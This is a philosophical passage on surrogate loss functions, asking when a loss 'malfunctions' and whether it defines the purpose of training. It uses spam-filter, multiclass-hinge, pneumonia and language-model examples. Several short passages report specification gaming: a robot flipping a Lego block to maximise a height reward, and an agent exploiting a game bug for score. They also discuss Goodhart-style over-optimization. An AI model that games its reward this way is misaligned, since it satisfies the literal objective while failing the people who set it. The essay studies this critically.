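A surrogate can also fail when the inputs are fine but some of the labels are wrong. *Boosting* methods build a classifier by adding up many simple rules, and a large class of them choose the weights of these rules by lowering a convex loss. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that these methods can fail at any rate of random label errors above zero and below one half. For each method and error rate, there is a data set that the method can learn to classify from clean labels, but on which it does no better than a coin toss when trained with the errors.

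Their construction needs only a few kinds of example. A version for the logistic loss uses four equally common kinds of message, all of them spam, with each message described by two numbers. A random tenth of the messages of each kind are mislabeled. The filter multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results.

| Kind of message | Its two numbers | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score after training on the faulty labels |
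|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 2.45 |
| B | 0.02, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| C and D | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

Weights of 1 and 0 classify every message correctly, but the weights with the lowest expected logistic loss, about 2.45 and 9.28, misclassify C and D, which make up half of all spam.

With correct labels, the first weight could grow without limit, and even a value of 0.02 would eventually give a high score. With the wrong labels, a very high score increases the loss, because one kind A message in ten is labeled as ordinary mail. The first weight therefore stays small, and the filter raises the score of B by increasing the second weight, which pushes the scores of C and D below zero.

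In 2023, Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson argued that the restriction to linear classifiers causes this result, not the loss. The example above supports their argument. If the filter could give each kind of message its own score, the logistic loss would be lowest when all four scores were about 2.2, and the filter would classify every message correctly.

It is equally possible to keep the linear filter and change the loss. The loss 1 − m, without the floor at zero, simply adds up the margins. If the weights have a fixed overall size, minimizing it makes them point in the direction of the average spam message, and all four kinds get a positive score. Random label errors weaken this average but don't change its direction. (The same loss fails on the ten messages with the outlier, because their average x is −1.1.)

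Replacing either the loss or the set of models can cure this failure, so it is hard to attribute the failure to one of them. Whoever combined them could be at fault, but only if there was reason to suspect that the labels were unreliable. Before 2008, few people would have known that mislabeling a tenth of the data could do so much harm. The person who mislabeled the messages also contributed, though any large collection will contain some wrong labels.

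### Three folders and no majority

The losses discussed so far would all succeed if the model were flexible enough, but the Crammer–Singer multiclass hinge loss can fail even with an unlimited choice of models. Suppose a program sorts mail into three folders by scoring each folder and choosing the one with the highest score. The loss for a message is max(0, 1 + r − s), where s is the correct folder's score and r is the highest score among the others. The loss is zero when the correct folder leads by at least 1.

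Suppose 40% of messages with a certain wording belong in folder A, 30% in B and 30% in C. The program can't tell these messages apart, so its best choice is to put them all in A, which is wrong 60% of the time. If A's score is higher than each of the others by d, and d is at most 1, the loss is 1 − d for the messages that belong in A and 1 + d for the rest.

| Lead of folder A | Average loss, probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Average loss, probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
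|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

When A's probability is 0.6, the average loss is lowest when A's score leads by 1, and the program picks the right folder. When A's probability is 0.4, any lead for A raises the average loss, which is lowest when all three scores are tied. If the program breaks the tie at random, it is wrong two-thirds of the time. More data or a better model can't help, because the tie is what minimizes this loss.

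Scoring folder A above the others lowers the loss on messages that belong in A and raises it by the same amount on all the others, so it reduces the total loss only when more than half of the messages belong in A. With two folders, the more common one always has at least half. The loss can therefore fail to favor the most common folder only when there are three or more, which may explain why the formula looks like a natural extension of the ordinary hinge loss.

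On this mail, the multiclass hinge loss seems clearly to malfunction by Franssen's test. Floridi and colleagues would compare it with cross-entropy, which is lowest when the program's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the program picks folder A. But a thing misfunctions only if it does its job and also causes harm. The loss doesn't do its job here, so they would treat the failure as a design error. Baker's test depends on whether the loss could possibly have performed its function, which is also the issue with phantom functions.

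### Is the multiclass hinge like a talisman?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates phantom functions with fertility talismans. Few people in Western culture now believe that these talismans work, but it is hard to deny that they are for ensuring fertility. Defenders of theories that base functions on past success or on actual contributions to a system could insist that talismans have no function. According to the encyclopedia, this is much less plausible than denying that a failed prototype has a function, because talismans, amulets and useless medicines are so common.

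According to Artiga, Preston finds such examples compelling but thinks no theory can satisfy every reasonable demand, and she gives up this one. She also argues that intentions can't account for all phantom functions. Tradition or respect for authority may lead people to keep making a thing even if nobody intends it to work or believes that it can. Artiga replies that this is a problem only for theories that require the intention to also explain why people copy the thing.

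A theory that accepts that talismans have functions also needs to exclude absurd claims about function. Sune Holm's example is a piece of cardboard with holes in it, which can't have the function of turning carbon dioxide into methane. Artiga cites Holm's later *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017) among the works that consider phantom functions a difficulty for theories based on selection. Houkes and Vermaas can exclude the cardboard because nothing supports the claim that it can make methane, but the same reasoning seems to exclude the talisman.

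Baker takes an intermediate position. Amulets and perpetual motion machines do have intended functions, even though they can't physically perform them. But Baker reserves "malfunction" for functions that something could perform, so an amulet that doesn't protect its owner fails without malfunctioning. Artiga thinks this goes too far, because an amulet is supposed to protect its owner and we can judge it defective by that standard. Artiga agrees, though, that amulets are marginal cases, partly because their function explains almost nothing about their shape or material.

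Whether the multiclass hinge loss has a phantom function depends on how we describe its job. If the job is to minimize errors whatever the probabilities, no use of the formula could do it, and on Baker's test the loss fails without malfunctioning. If the job is to keep errors rare on the mail people actually have, the loss can often do it. For example, most photographs of handwritten digits clearly show one digit, so the most likely answer has a probability far above one half.

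The second description seems better. Unlike an amulet's function, the loss's function explains its structure, since each part of the formula helps push the right answer ahead of its nearest rival. The loss has also performed this function successfully. A better example of a phantom function is using the 0–1 loss to supply corrections for gradient descent, which doesn't work on any mail.

Houkes and Vermaas suggest that a broken thing may keep its function if someone can repair it. Artiga objects that a thing would then gain or lose functions whenever people invented a new repair method. The suggestion is even less helpful for formulas. A phone remains the same phone after it is repaired, but changing the multiclass hinge loss to fix it produces a different loss.

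Crammer and Singer are hardly at fault for a loss that works on many problems, provided that nobody oversells it. Whoever chose it is at fault if the mail often has no majority folder and the weakness is well known. Anyone who passes on a wrong description can also share the blame. The manual for scikit-learn's linear classifiers has called this loss theoretically interesting because it is "consistent", which usually means that a loss leads to the fewest errors given enough data and a rich enough set of models. A user who relied on that would have had an apparently good reason to choose the loss for the kind of mail on which it fails.

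### Ignoring the instructions

The hinge loss is meant to be used with labels of +1 and −1. Suppose a user has 400 spam messages and 600 ordinary ones and labels the ordinary ones 0, as many other programs require. The margin of an ordinary message, which is its label times its score, is then always 0, so its hinge loss is always 1 and its slope is always 0. Training therefore never corrects the filter for misfiling ordinary mail, and the filter can reach the lowest possible average loss, 0.6, by calling every message spam.

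Giving a hinge loss the wrong labels differs from using it for some other purpose. Floridi and colleagues mention a telephone that someone uses as a doorstop. If it doesn't hold the door, it isn't a malfunctioning doorstop, because it isn't a doorstop. The user with the wrong labels wants to use the hinge loss for its intended purpose but leaves out a necessary step. This is more like putting diesel in a gasoline engine.

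On Baker's test, the loss doesn't malfunction, because the conditions are not those its designers intended and a competent operator would have read the instructions. It doesn't malfunction on Franssen's test either, since the user has a reason to change the labels and not the loss. Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue in *Miscomputation* that the usual philosophical notion of malfunction covers only one kind of computing error, but no kind of computing error occurs here, because the program computes max(0, 1 − 0) correctly.

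The user is at fault if the manual states which labels to use, and the manual's writer is at fault if it doesn't. A programmer could also have made the routine reject a label of 0, and some libraries convert it to −1 automatically. Someone used to this conversion may move to a library without it and never notice the difference.

### Whether the loss still has the function

The tests of malfunction depend on knowing what a thing is for, but under some theories of function, a loss may not have the function it seems to fail at.

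| Failure | Intentional theory | Etiological theory | System theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the code | It fails, because the programmer meant it to compute the hinge loss | It fails if it is a faulty copy of working routines | It doesn't have the function, because it can't supply useful corrections |
| Outlier | It fails the makers, who chose it to keep errors rare | It keeps its function in conditions unlike those of its past successes | It supplies its usual slopes, but they lead to a bad filter |
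| Multiclass hinge with no majority | It fails if its chooser wanted the fewest errors | It fails if people copied it because it kept errors rare elsewhere | Its corrections explain the tie |
| Labels of 0 | It fails the user, but only because the user didn't follow the plan | It keeps its function in conditions unlike those of its past successes | It supplies corrections for spam only |

The system theory explains these results without giving any reason to call them failures. De Ridder suggests using one theory to establish what an artifact ought to do, and then an explanation of its workings to show how it was *supposed* to do it. For the multiclass hinge loss, the explanation would be that a lead for the most likely folder was supposed to lower the average loss, but does so only when that folder has a majority.

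On the etiological theory, whether a loss function is malfunctioning in a given use can change over time. Suppose people learned about the weakness of the multiclass hinge loss and from then on used it only where one answer was nearly certain. On the version of the theory that counts only recent selection, its function might eventually narrow to keeping errors rare on problems of that kind. Using it on mail without a majority folder would then fall outside its function, and the fault would lie entirely with the person who chose it.

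## Whether a failing surrogate still defines what training is for

The makers of a spam filter may discover that the hinge loss suits their mail so badly that each training step adds errors. The computer will keep lowering the hinge loss anyway, because its update rule doesn't count errors. Whether the run's purpose is then to reach a low hinge loss, whatever its makers had hoped, depends partly on what it means for a loss to "define" training.

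### Three senses of "define"

A loss can define a training run in at least three ways:

- **It can state the problem.** "Which weights give the lowest average hinge loss on these messages?" is a mathematical question, and it has an answer whether or not anybody cares about it.
- **It can steer the procedure.** The slopes of the loss determine how each step changes the weights.
- **It can set the purpose.** The run is then a success if it reaches a low loss and a failure if it doesn't.

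Descriptions of training often conflate measuring a model's success with guiding its updates. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) introduces the loss as a measure of how successful a model is, then adds that its form usually reflects a balance between the problem and the computational constraints of minimizing it. Those constraints are separate from success, since the 0–1 loss counts classification errors directly but is hard to minimize. *Task-based Loss Functions in Computer Vision* (2025) lists both giving the direction for updates and measuring the objective as jobs of a loss. Alex Turner's comparison of a loss to a chisel concerns only how it guides updates.

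A surrogate that fails its users still defines an optimization problem and guides training, so the dispute is only about whether it also defines the purpose of training. In the earlier example of newsletters with ten links, gradient descent correctly lowered the hinge loss while the error rate rose from 25% to 75%.

The stated problem can differ from the purpose of training even when training goes well. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write the quantity that training minimizes as the sum of two terms. One measures performance on the available data. The other is a regularization term, such as a penalty on large weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength. Suppose the filter's average hinge loss is 0.04 and the penalty adds 0.09. Most of the total is then the penalty, which doesn't measure how well the filter classifies mail. Maier and colleagues hold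 that the performance term would be enough with unlimited data and computing power, so the penalty is an aid, and nobody need want small weights for their own sake.

### The argument from retained function

If a surrogate keeps its function when it fails, there seems to be a quick argument that it doesn't set the purpose of the run:

1. A thing keeps its proper function when it fails to perform it.
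2. A surrogate's proper function is to serve the target.
3. A training run takes its purpose from what its parts are there to serve.
4. So a run whose surrogate fails is still for the target.

The first premise holds on both intentional and etiological theories. Cummins's system theory leaves no room for malfunction, so the argument can't be made on that theory. But his theory doesn't support the rival conclusion either. It can explain how the run reaches a low hinge loss and a high error rate, but on his theory the run is for neither. The claim that the run is *for* a low loss therefore requires one of the other theories.

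The claim that surrogates are for serving the target has exceptions. A researcher who trains a filter only to compare two optimizers, and then deletes it, has no target for the filter. Even then, a low loss isn't the purpose of the run. If the loss hardly falls, the run still succeeds, because the researcher learns that one optimizer is slow. On the etiological theory, a loss that has never helped anyone is another exception, because no past success explains why people copy it.

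The weakest premise is that a run takes its purpose from its parts. A car isn't for slowing down just because its brakes are for slowing it down. The argument may also be circular. On the intentional theory, the hinge loss is for keeping errors rare because the makers wanted the run to produce a filter that makes few errors, so we can't use the loss's function to establish what they wanted from the run.

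*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. It treats advanced AI systems as artifacts whose ends people impose from outside, through design, training and deployment, much as a carpenter makes wood into something to sleep on. Hardware supports a computing service, which supports a trained model, which supports a product inside some institution. People can impose different ends at each of these levels, and Fourie notes that the ends may agree, conflict or partly overlap. An end at one level therefore need not pass to the next. For example, a team may train a filter to keep errors rare for a company that mainly wants to sell storage space.

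The argument works better if we start from the run. People start a run, or copy its recipe, to get a filter that makes few errors, and they include the hinge loss because they expect it to help. If they find that it doesn't, they have no reason to change what they want from the run, so they change the loss. This version doesn't assume that a run gets its purpose from the purposes of its parts.

It also fits how people judge whether a run has worked. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the philosopher David Pears's suggestion that anyone who acts intentionally must know what activity they are engaged in and when they have succeeded. The filter's makers know they have succeeded when they count few misfiled messages. They can't know this from a low hinge loss, at least not on mail for which that loss is a poor fit.

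Ferrario's account of AI systems leads to a similar result for the finished product. On this account, two systems are the same system of a kind if they have the same technical function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. The loss is not one of these conditions. If a bank retrained its credit-scoring system on a different loss and the system remained equally trustworthy, it would apparently still be the same system, with the same function.

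### Training as nothing but minimization

A critic could reply that this describes only the people involved, and that training itself is just the minimization of the stated loss. On this view, the makers' hopes explain why they started the run but aren't part of it.

Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, defends a view like this about computer programs. Rapaport asks whether a program has to mention its goal, as in "In order to accomplish goal G, do A", or can simply be "Do A", and argues for the shorter form. A program that performs arbitrary, unrelated arithmetic is still a program. A program written to compute one thing may compute another and still be a perfectly good expression of an algorithm. Rapaport quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that evolution can have produced us by an algorithmic process without being an algorithm *for* producing us. Similarly, gradient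 descent on the hinge loss could produce a spam filter without being an algorithm for producing one.

Rapaport accepts that commercial programs have purposes and claims only that we can study a program without mentioning them. We can study a training run the same way, as the system theory does, but that doesn't show that the run has no purpose, or that its purpose is a low loss. "Do A" contains no goal, so a critic who says that the run is for minimizing the loss has reintroduced a goal and needs a reason for choosing that one.

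One of Rapaport's own examples suggests why the makers' goal is hard to leave out. His wife gave him written instructions for the morning paperwork and banking at her restaurant. They had gaps, and he felt he needed to know what the work was for to fill them. He concluded that she had given him a sketch of an algorithm, and that a complete one would have made knowing the purpose unnecessary. "Train on the hinge loss" is also a sketch. It leaves out which messages to collect, how large the steps should be, and when to stop, and the makers settle these questions by thinking about misfiled mail. The computer can then run the completed recipe without any goal, but the makers will have shaped that recipe to serve their goal.

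The critic also has to say which loss training minimizes. Maier and colleagues call the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, where satisfying the objective means having the lowest expected loss over all real cases. They reject the assumption for three reasons. The available set of models may not contain the best one (*approximation error*), the training examples are only a sample of the real cases (*estimation error*), and training usually stops before reaching the lowest loss even on that sample (*optimization error*).

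Suppose a tiny language model predicts whether "rain" or "snow" comes after "heavy". The next word is "rain" 70% of the time in the language as a whole, but it is "rain" in eight of the ten training sentences. Training on cross-entropy raises the model's probability for "rain" from a starting value of 0.5.

| Probability given to "rain" | Loss on the ten sentences | Expected loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
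| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.639 |

The loss on the sample is lowest at 0.8, and the expected loss on new text is lowest at 0.7. A run that stops at 0.7, before reaching 0.8, fails to minimize the sample loss but produces the best possible model. Here the optimization gap is −0.028, which exactly cancels the estimation gap of 0.028, although Maier and colleagues state that each of their three gaps is zero or larger. Their practical conclusion still holds, because a run would stop at exactly the right point only by luck.

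If training meant minimizing the loss on the examples, this run would be a failure, and so would most runs that use early stopping. If it means minimizing the expected loss on new text, the computer never calculates the quantity being minimized. The critic could say instead that training *lowers* the loss on the examples. That is true, but it describes only how training adjusts the model.

### What governs what

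The critic's best option is to treat the loss as a specification. According to Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, software that doesn't conform to its specification counts as incorrect. In *Varieties of Correctness* (2018), he recalls the radiation-therapy machine Therac-25, in which software mistakes had fatal consequences. If the loss is a specification, then a disagreement between the loss and the trained model counts against the model.

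Raymond Turner argues in *Computational Intention* (2020) that a definition becomes a specification only when somebody uses it as one. His example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, which is 6 for 18 and 12. By itself, this definition is mathematics and sets no requirement for any program. If a programmer sets out to compute the greatest common divisor and the program returns 3 for 18 and 12, the programmer keeps the definition and fixes the program. But suppose someone finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times, and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. When it returns 3 for 18 and 12, that person keeps the program and gives up the guess.

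The two cases have the same definition and the same mismatch, but differ in what people revise, which Raymond Turner calls the direction of governance. The programmer used the definition as a specification, and the finder used it as a theory.

The critic can then say that if the makers use the hinge loss as their specification, a filter with a low hinge loss is correct even if it blocks every newsletter. But on this account, the authority of the loss comes from the makers, so the formula can't set the purpose of a run by itself. The makers must also be willing to keep it as their specification when they see the newsletters being blocked.

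Specifications can also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the criteria for judging a specification come from the intentions of customers and users. The article's example is a phone app that filters out calls from call centers. The specification might require the app to keep a list of the centers' numbers, update it every few days, and block any call from a number on the list. If the call centers changed their numbers every morning, an app could meet this specification perfectly and block hardly any of their calls. The programmers would have done their job, but the specification would need to change.

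Alan Turing distinguished *errors of functioning*, in which a machine doesn't do what its instructions require, from *errors of conclusion*, in which it follows its instructions and still fails at its task. A filter that reaches the lowest hinge loss but blocks the newsletters has made an error of conclusion. This category makes sense only if the task is something other than following the instructions.

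### Standard, instrument or both

Raymond Turner's question about what gets revised is easy to put to a training run, and the answer varies with the kind of mismatch.

| What the makers find | What they usually change | What they used as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The code returns m − 1 and the formula is 1 − m | The code | The formula |
| The hinge loss climbs at every step | The step size or the optimizer | A falling hinge loss |
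| The hinge loss is low and the filter blocks newsletters | The loss, the data or the set of models | Few misfiled messages |

So the loss is a standard for the code and the optimizer, and an instrument for the makers. We would expect this from Raymond Turner's layered picture of software, as the encyclopedia presents it, in which each level sets the requirements for the level below and implements those of the level above. The specification is a standard for the program, which is in turn a standard for the machine that runs it.

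Some researchers already deliberately separate the standard a network should meet from the loss used to train it. People who verify neural networks try to prove that a network has some property, for example that tiny changes to a picture never change its answer. The property they prove may differ from the version used in training. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes a single language in which people would write the property once, and software would then translate it for both verification and training. The written property would be the standard, and the training loss would be generated from it, much as a compiler generates machine code from source code.

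Reinforcement learning provides a harder test, because designers often write the reward as if it were the goal. DeepMind's 2020 post *Specification gaming* collects cases in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, designers wanted a robot to stack one Lego block on another. They rewarded it for the height of the first block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead. The post contrasts this with Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a pivotal move that surprised human experts.

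The Lego and Go systems both scored well in ways nobody expected. The designers of the Lego task blamed the reward, but nobody wanted to change the rules of Go. DeepMind admits that it has no objective way to separate such solutions, and places them on a spectrum according to how correct the specification is. If the reward set the purpose, no spectrum would be needed, because flipping the block would simply be a clever way to succeed. In Go, the reward nearly matches the purpose, because players already want to win under the rules.

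How far to train also depends on whether the loss is a standard or an instrument. If a low loss is the purpose, more training is better as long as the loss keeps falling. If the loss is an instrument, lowering it further may stop helping at some point. Maier and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when people optimize hard for it. They argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization.

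The filter's makers can manage without such a limit only because they can count errors on held-out mail and notice the breaking point when errors begin to climb. A developer who wants a system to satisfy human preferences in general has no comparable count, so Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger for those systems. Their further claim that severe failure is the default under strong optimization relies on mathematical conditions that they consider plausible for such systems but don't establish.

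### Keeping a loss that has the wrong costs

People sometimes knowingly use a loss that fails to represent what they want. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a network checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Missing a case can be life-threatening, and a false alarm is an inconvenience, so suppose doctors consider a miss 99 times as bad. The obvious approach is to train with a loss that penalizes misses 99 times as heavily.

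The team compared this with training on an ordinary, unweighted loss and adjusting the network's predictions afterwards. They judged both by the weighted loss, which represents what the doctors want. Unweighted training with later adjustment did better at every stage of training and in every run. Ignoring the weights during training also worked better in a test with a different type of network on the CIFAR image collection. The team's explanation is that the weighted loss gives the right incentive for choosing an answer but a weaker incentive for learning to tell patients apart.

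With two classes, the weights distort predictions. If a patient's chance of pneumonia is q, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is 99q / (99q + 1 − q) rather than q.

| Real chance of pneumonia | Best prediction, unweighted loss | Best prediction, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The weighted loss pushes the predictions for patients with a 50% chance and a 90% chance to nearly the same value, so the network gains little by learning the difference. With the unweighted loss, a hospital can apply the formula afterwards, or flag every patient whose predicted chance is above 1%. The effect is better supported than this explanation, which comes from an economic model that treats the network as if it first formed probabilities and then chose an answer. Two applications are also too few to show that weighting usually backfires,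 and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted losses have improved results on benchmark datasets.

A hospital that took this advice would knowingly train on a loss that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Used alone, with a cut-off at 50%, the resulting network would dismiss a patient with a 40% chance of pneumonia. Yet the purpose of training is clearly still to catch pneumonia at the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that the doctors accept, because the hospital judges the result by the weighted loss and uses the unweighted loss only as a means of training.

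This makes it doubtful that the unweighted loss is failing. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the use plan includes the later adjustment, and the loss works as part of that plan, though it would fail in a plan without the adjustment.

Other benefits could compete with the target. Suppose a company knows that the hinge loss misfiles more of its mail than cross-entropy would, but keeps it because training finishes in an hour. If the company would give it up once errors became bad enough, keeping errors low is still part of the purpose, and the company is trading accuracy against time. If it would keep the hinge loss no matter how many messages were misfiled, the run is no longer for sorting mail well, even if the company says it is. The purpose would then have changed because of the company's priorities, not because the surrogate failed.

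### Fitting a distribution

Some tasks seem to have no target apart from the loss, so it looks as though the loss must set the purpose of training. For example, a statistician may want only a good model of how often each word occurs, and train on cross-entropy because it measures how well the model's probabilities fit the data.

Even in this case, the loss on the examples is a surrogate. The statistician wants a model that fits the language, and the "heavy rain" example showed that the probability with the lowest loss on ten sentences doesn't fit the language best. The surrogate and its target use the same formula and differ only in the data, but that difference is enough for the surrogate to fail.

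The expected loss on new text is a better candidate for what sets the purpose of training. Suppose the true probabilities of three words are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the statistician has to choose between two imperfect models.

| Model | Its three probabilities | Expected cross-entropy | Total squared difference from the real probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.505, 0.495, 0 | infinite | 0.00015 |
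| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.923 | 0.0542 |

B scores better on cross-entropy, because A gives no chance to a word that sometimes occurs, but A scores much better on squared difference. The real probabilities would score best on both measures, but as Maier and colleagues emphasize, a trained model almost never reaches that ideal. When it doesn't, "fits better" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, so the choice of loss helps set the purpose of training.

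How firmly a failing surrogate defines what training is for depends on what the statistician would revise when it fails. If one misprint in a million words made the cross-entropy of an otherwise excellent model infinite, most statisticians would probably ignore the misprint or give every word a small minimum probability. They would be using cross-entropy as a theory of good fit, in Raymond Turner's sense, and correcting it with a judgment they hadn't written down. A statistician who insisted that the model was infinitely bad would be using cross-entropy as a specification.

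Training a large language model usually does have a target beyond fitting text, though it can appear not to. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes what designers want a system to do, the proxy objective they specify, and what the system actually does. It describes predicting the next word as a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. A company that trains a language model to answer questions wants good answers, so it would be disappointed by a model that predicted text very well but answered badly.

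It is also hard to see how a loss could set a purpose if it were free to change. *Subjective functions* (2025) explains that when a method learns the loss itself, researchers typically tie that loss to some outside measure of performance. Otherwise the loss could become vacuous, for instance by giving every output the highest reward. Any model, even an untrained one, minimizes a loss that is zero for every output. So even people who adopt a loss as their aim have to hold it fixed for success to mean anything.

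### When a low score becomes the aim

A loss can also start as a means to something else and gradually become the goal itself. Raymond Turner describes a process that could bring this about. Software developers interview clients, form a theory of what the clients want, and revise it whenever it proves wrong. Once the theory seems stable, the developers use it as a specification and judge the software by it. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says the theory has been "hardened into a rule".

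Suppose the filter's makers guess that blocking a newsletter is five times as bad as letting spam through, and weight their loss accordingly. Customers complain, so the makers raise the weight to twenty, and when the complaints stop they write that number into the training recipe. Years later, other engineers judge every new filter by this loss, and nobody remembers the complaints. If customers' wishes then change and the engineers still call the filter with the lowest loss the best one, the loss has replaced customers' wishes as their standard.

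On the intentional theory, the purpose of these engineers' runs is to get a low weighted loss. On the etiological theory, the result is the same but comes more slowly. The loss changes function once people copy it mainly because it makes their scores comparable, just as the Basset Hound's ears changed function. The company still sells the filter to sort its customers' mail, so the ends at the two levels now conflict in the way Fourie describes. The engineers can make a low score their aim by agreeing on it, but their agreement doesn't improve the corrections for customers.

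No training loss seems to have a well-documented history of completing this shift. The nearest recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Maier and colleagues point out that people commonly describe the field as producing agents whose goal is to maximize the *return*, the expected total reward, and that its most influential introductory textbook does the same. Designers mostly introduce rewards as a way to get some behavior, so people now describe a proxy as the goal.

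This may be only a matter of vocabulary. "Goal" in a textbook can mean the mathematical problem that the agent faces, which may differ from what researchers want. Researchers' actions are better evidence of what they want. Those who complained about the flipped Lego block evidently still cared about stacking. The team that discovered Disco57 on Atari games then tested it in environments that were not used during the search, which would have been pointless if they had wanted only high Atari scores.

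By contrast, when a student trains an agent only to beat the published score on one game, that run is for the score, and the student may be delighted if the agent reaches it by exploiting a bug in the game. But the student's aim doesn't become the purpose of everyone else's runs on the same game. The score would stop standing for skill at the game only if many students had this aim and reviewers accepted the exploit as progress.

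## What a trained model's parts are for when the loss is flawed

The hinge loss can serve people badly even while they still want few misfiled messages. But training also produces a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss as written, including any mistakes in it. If a history of selection can give a loss a function, it may also give functions to weights, groups of weights, and the patterns of activity they produce. Those functions could differ from anything the makers wanted.

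### Functions that come from training

Philosophers who apply etiological theories to networks mostly want to know whether a network's inner states represent anything. On *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it. For example, small, dark, moving things trigger a visual state in toads. Later toads have this state because it helped earlier toads catch more flies, so the state represents small, dark, moving things.

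Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that a configuration of weights in a large language model gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss during training. Configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that help an animal reproduce do.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A separate program could work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed as expected. The weights that track the board would then have the functions of tracking the squares, thereby helping to predict the next move, and thereby lowering the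 loss. The loss suited the task in this case, so the example doesn't show what happens when the loss is flawed.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) distinguishes what different kinds of learning can produce. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. On this view, a feature gets a function if it became stable because of its effects. In AlexNet, the image network that Krizhevsky and colleagues built, a pattern of activity may correlate with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda", so those weights have the function of producing that answer for pandas.

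But Butlin denies that AlexNet has goals. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the right answer for the current picture, and the network's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, and the learning method can credit earlier actions for later rewards. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while another gives no reward but leads to a screen where the next press gives 10. Q-learning, a common method, moves its estimate for each action toward the immediate reward plus a fraction, say 0.9, of the best value available next. The estimates approach 1 for the first button and 9 for the second, so the system learns to press the second, even though it gives no immediate reward. Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way come to have goals. Language models trained only to predict the next word don't, because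 their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs.

Because of this difference, a bad loss can give some of a classifier's parts unwanted functions, whereas a bad reward could give a whole system an unwanted goal. For example, the designers of one robot wanted it to stack Lego blocks, but its reward measured the height of a block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. On Butlin's account, that height would plausibly have been the robot's goal.

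### Likely text and true text

Many language models go through more than one kind of training, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that each kind gives them a different task. Like Butlin, Williams looks for the effects that made a model's dispositions stable. The first stage, pretraining, lowers cross-entropy on the next word, so it stabilizes a disposition to produce likely text. Likely text is often true, but only its likelihood influences the corrections. Likelihood plays the role of size in Sober's toy, and truth plays the role of color, which only happens to go with size.

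Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but if its function is to predict what people write, it would be performing that function perfectly.

Companies often tune a pretrained model using human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network rates highly. Reviewers may judge answers by how honest and helpful they are. Williams argues that an answer's appropriateness, including its truth, then helps to cause the corrections to the model, so a tuned model can acquire the function of giving appropriate answers.

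The second network is itself a surrogate for the reviewers, who stand in for whatever the company wants. If reviewers prefer confident answers, even false ones, tuning will stabilize confidence as well. Williams's argument therefore supports truth as a function only to the extent that truth affected the ratings.

Williams also suggests how to find out what an internal part of a model contributes. Writers may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's internal arrangement of places to fit either the facts about capitals or the statistics of text, and see which change helps more. A change would help a model with only pretraining if it led to likelier text, and a tuned model if it led to truer answers.

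Chen and colleagues tried part of this in 2023. They shifted the internal activity for a city away from the values that matched its real location, and two pretrained models became worse at naming its country. Williams objects that they graded the answers against the facts, although neither model had been tuned for truth. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival explanation from text statistics.

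### A weight that does its job

In the earlier example of a spam filter with one outlier, the function of the filter's only weight, w, differs from the function of the loss. Nine of the ten spam messages have x = 1, and the tenth has x = −20. At w = 0.5, the slope of the average hinge loss is 1.1, because the outlier outweighs the other nine messages by 20 to 9. If each step is one-tenth of the slope, w falls to 0.39, 0.28, 0.17, 0.06 and then −0.05, where the average loss is lowest.

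The weight has the value −0.05 because that value lowers the hinge loss by giving the tenth message a score of 1. On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, the weight performs its function perfectly. Training can't have given it the function of keeping errors rare, because the first four steps changed no answers and the fifth raised the number of errors from one to nine.

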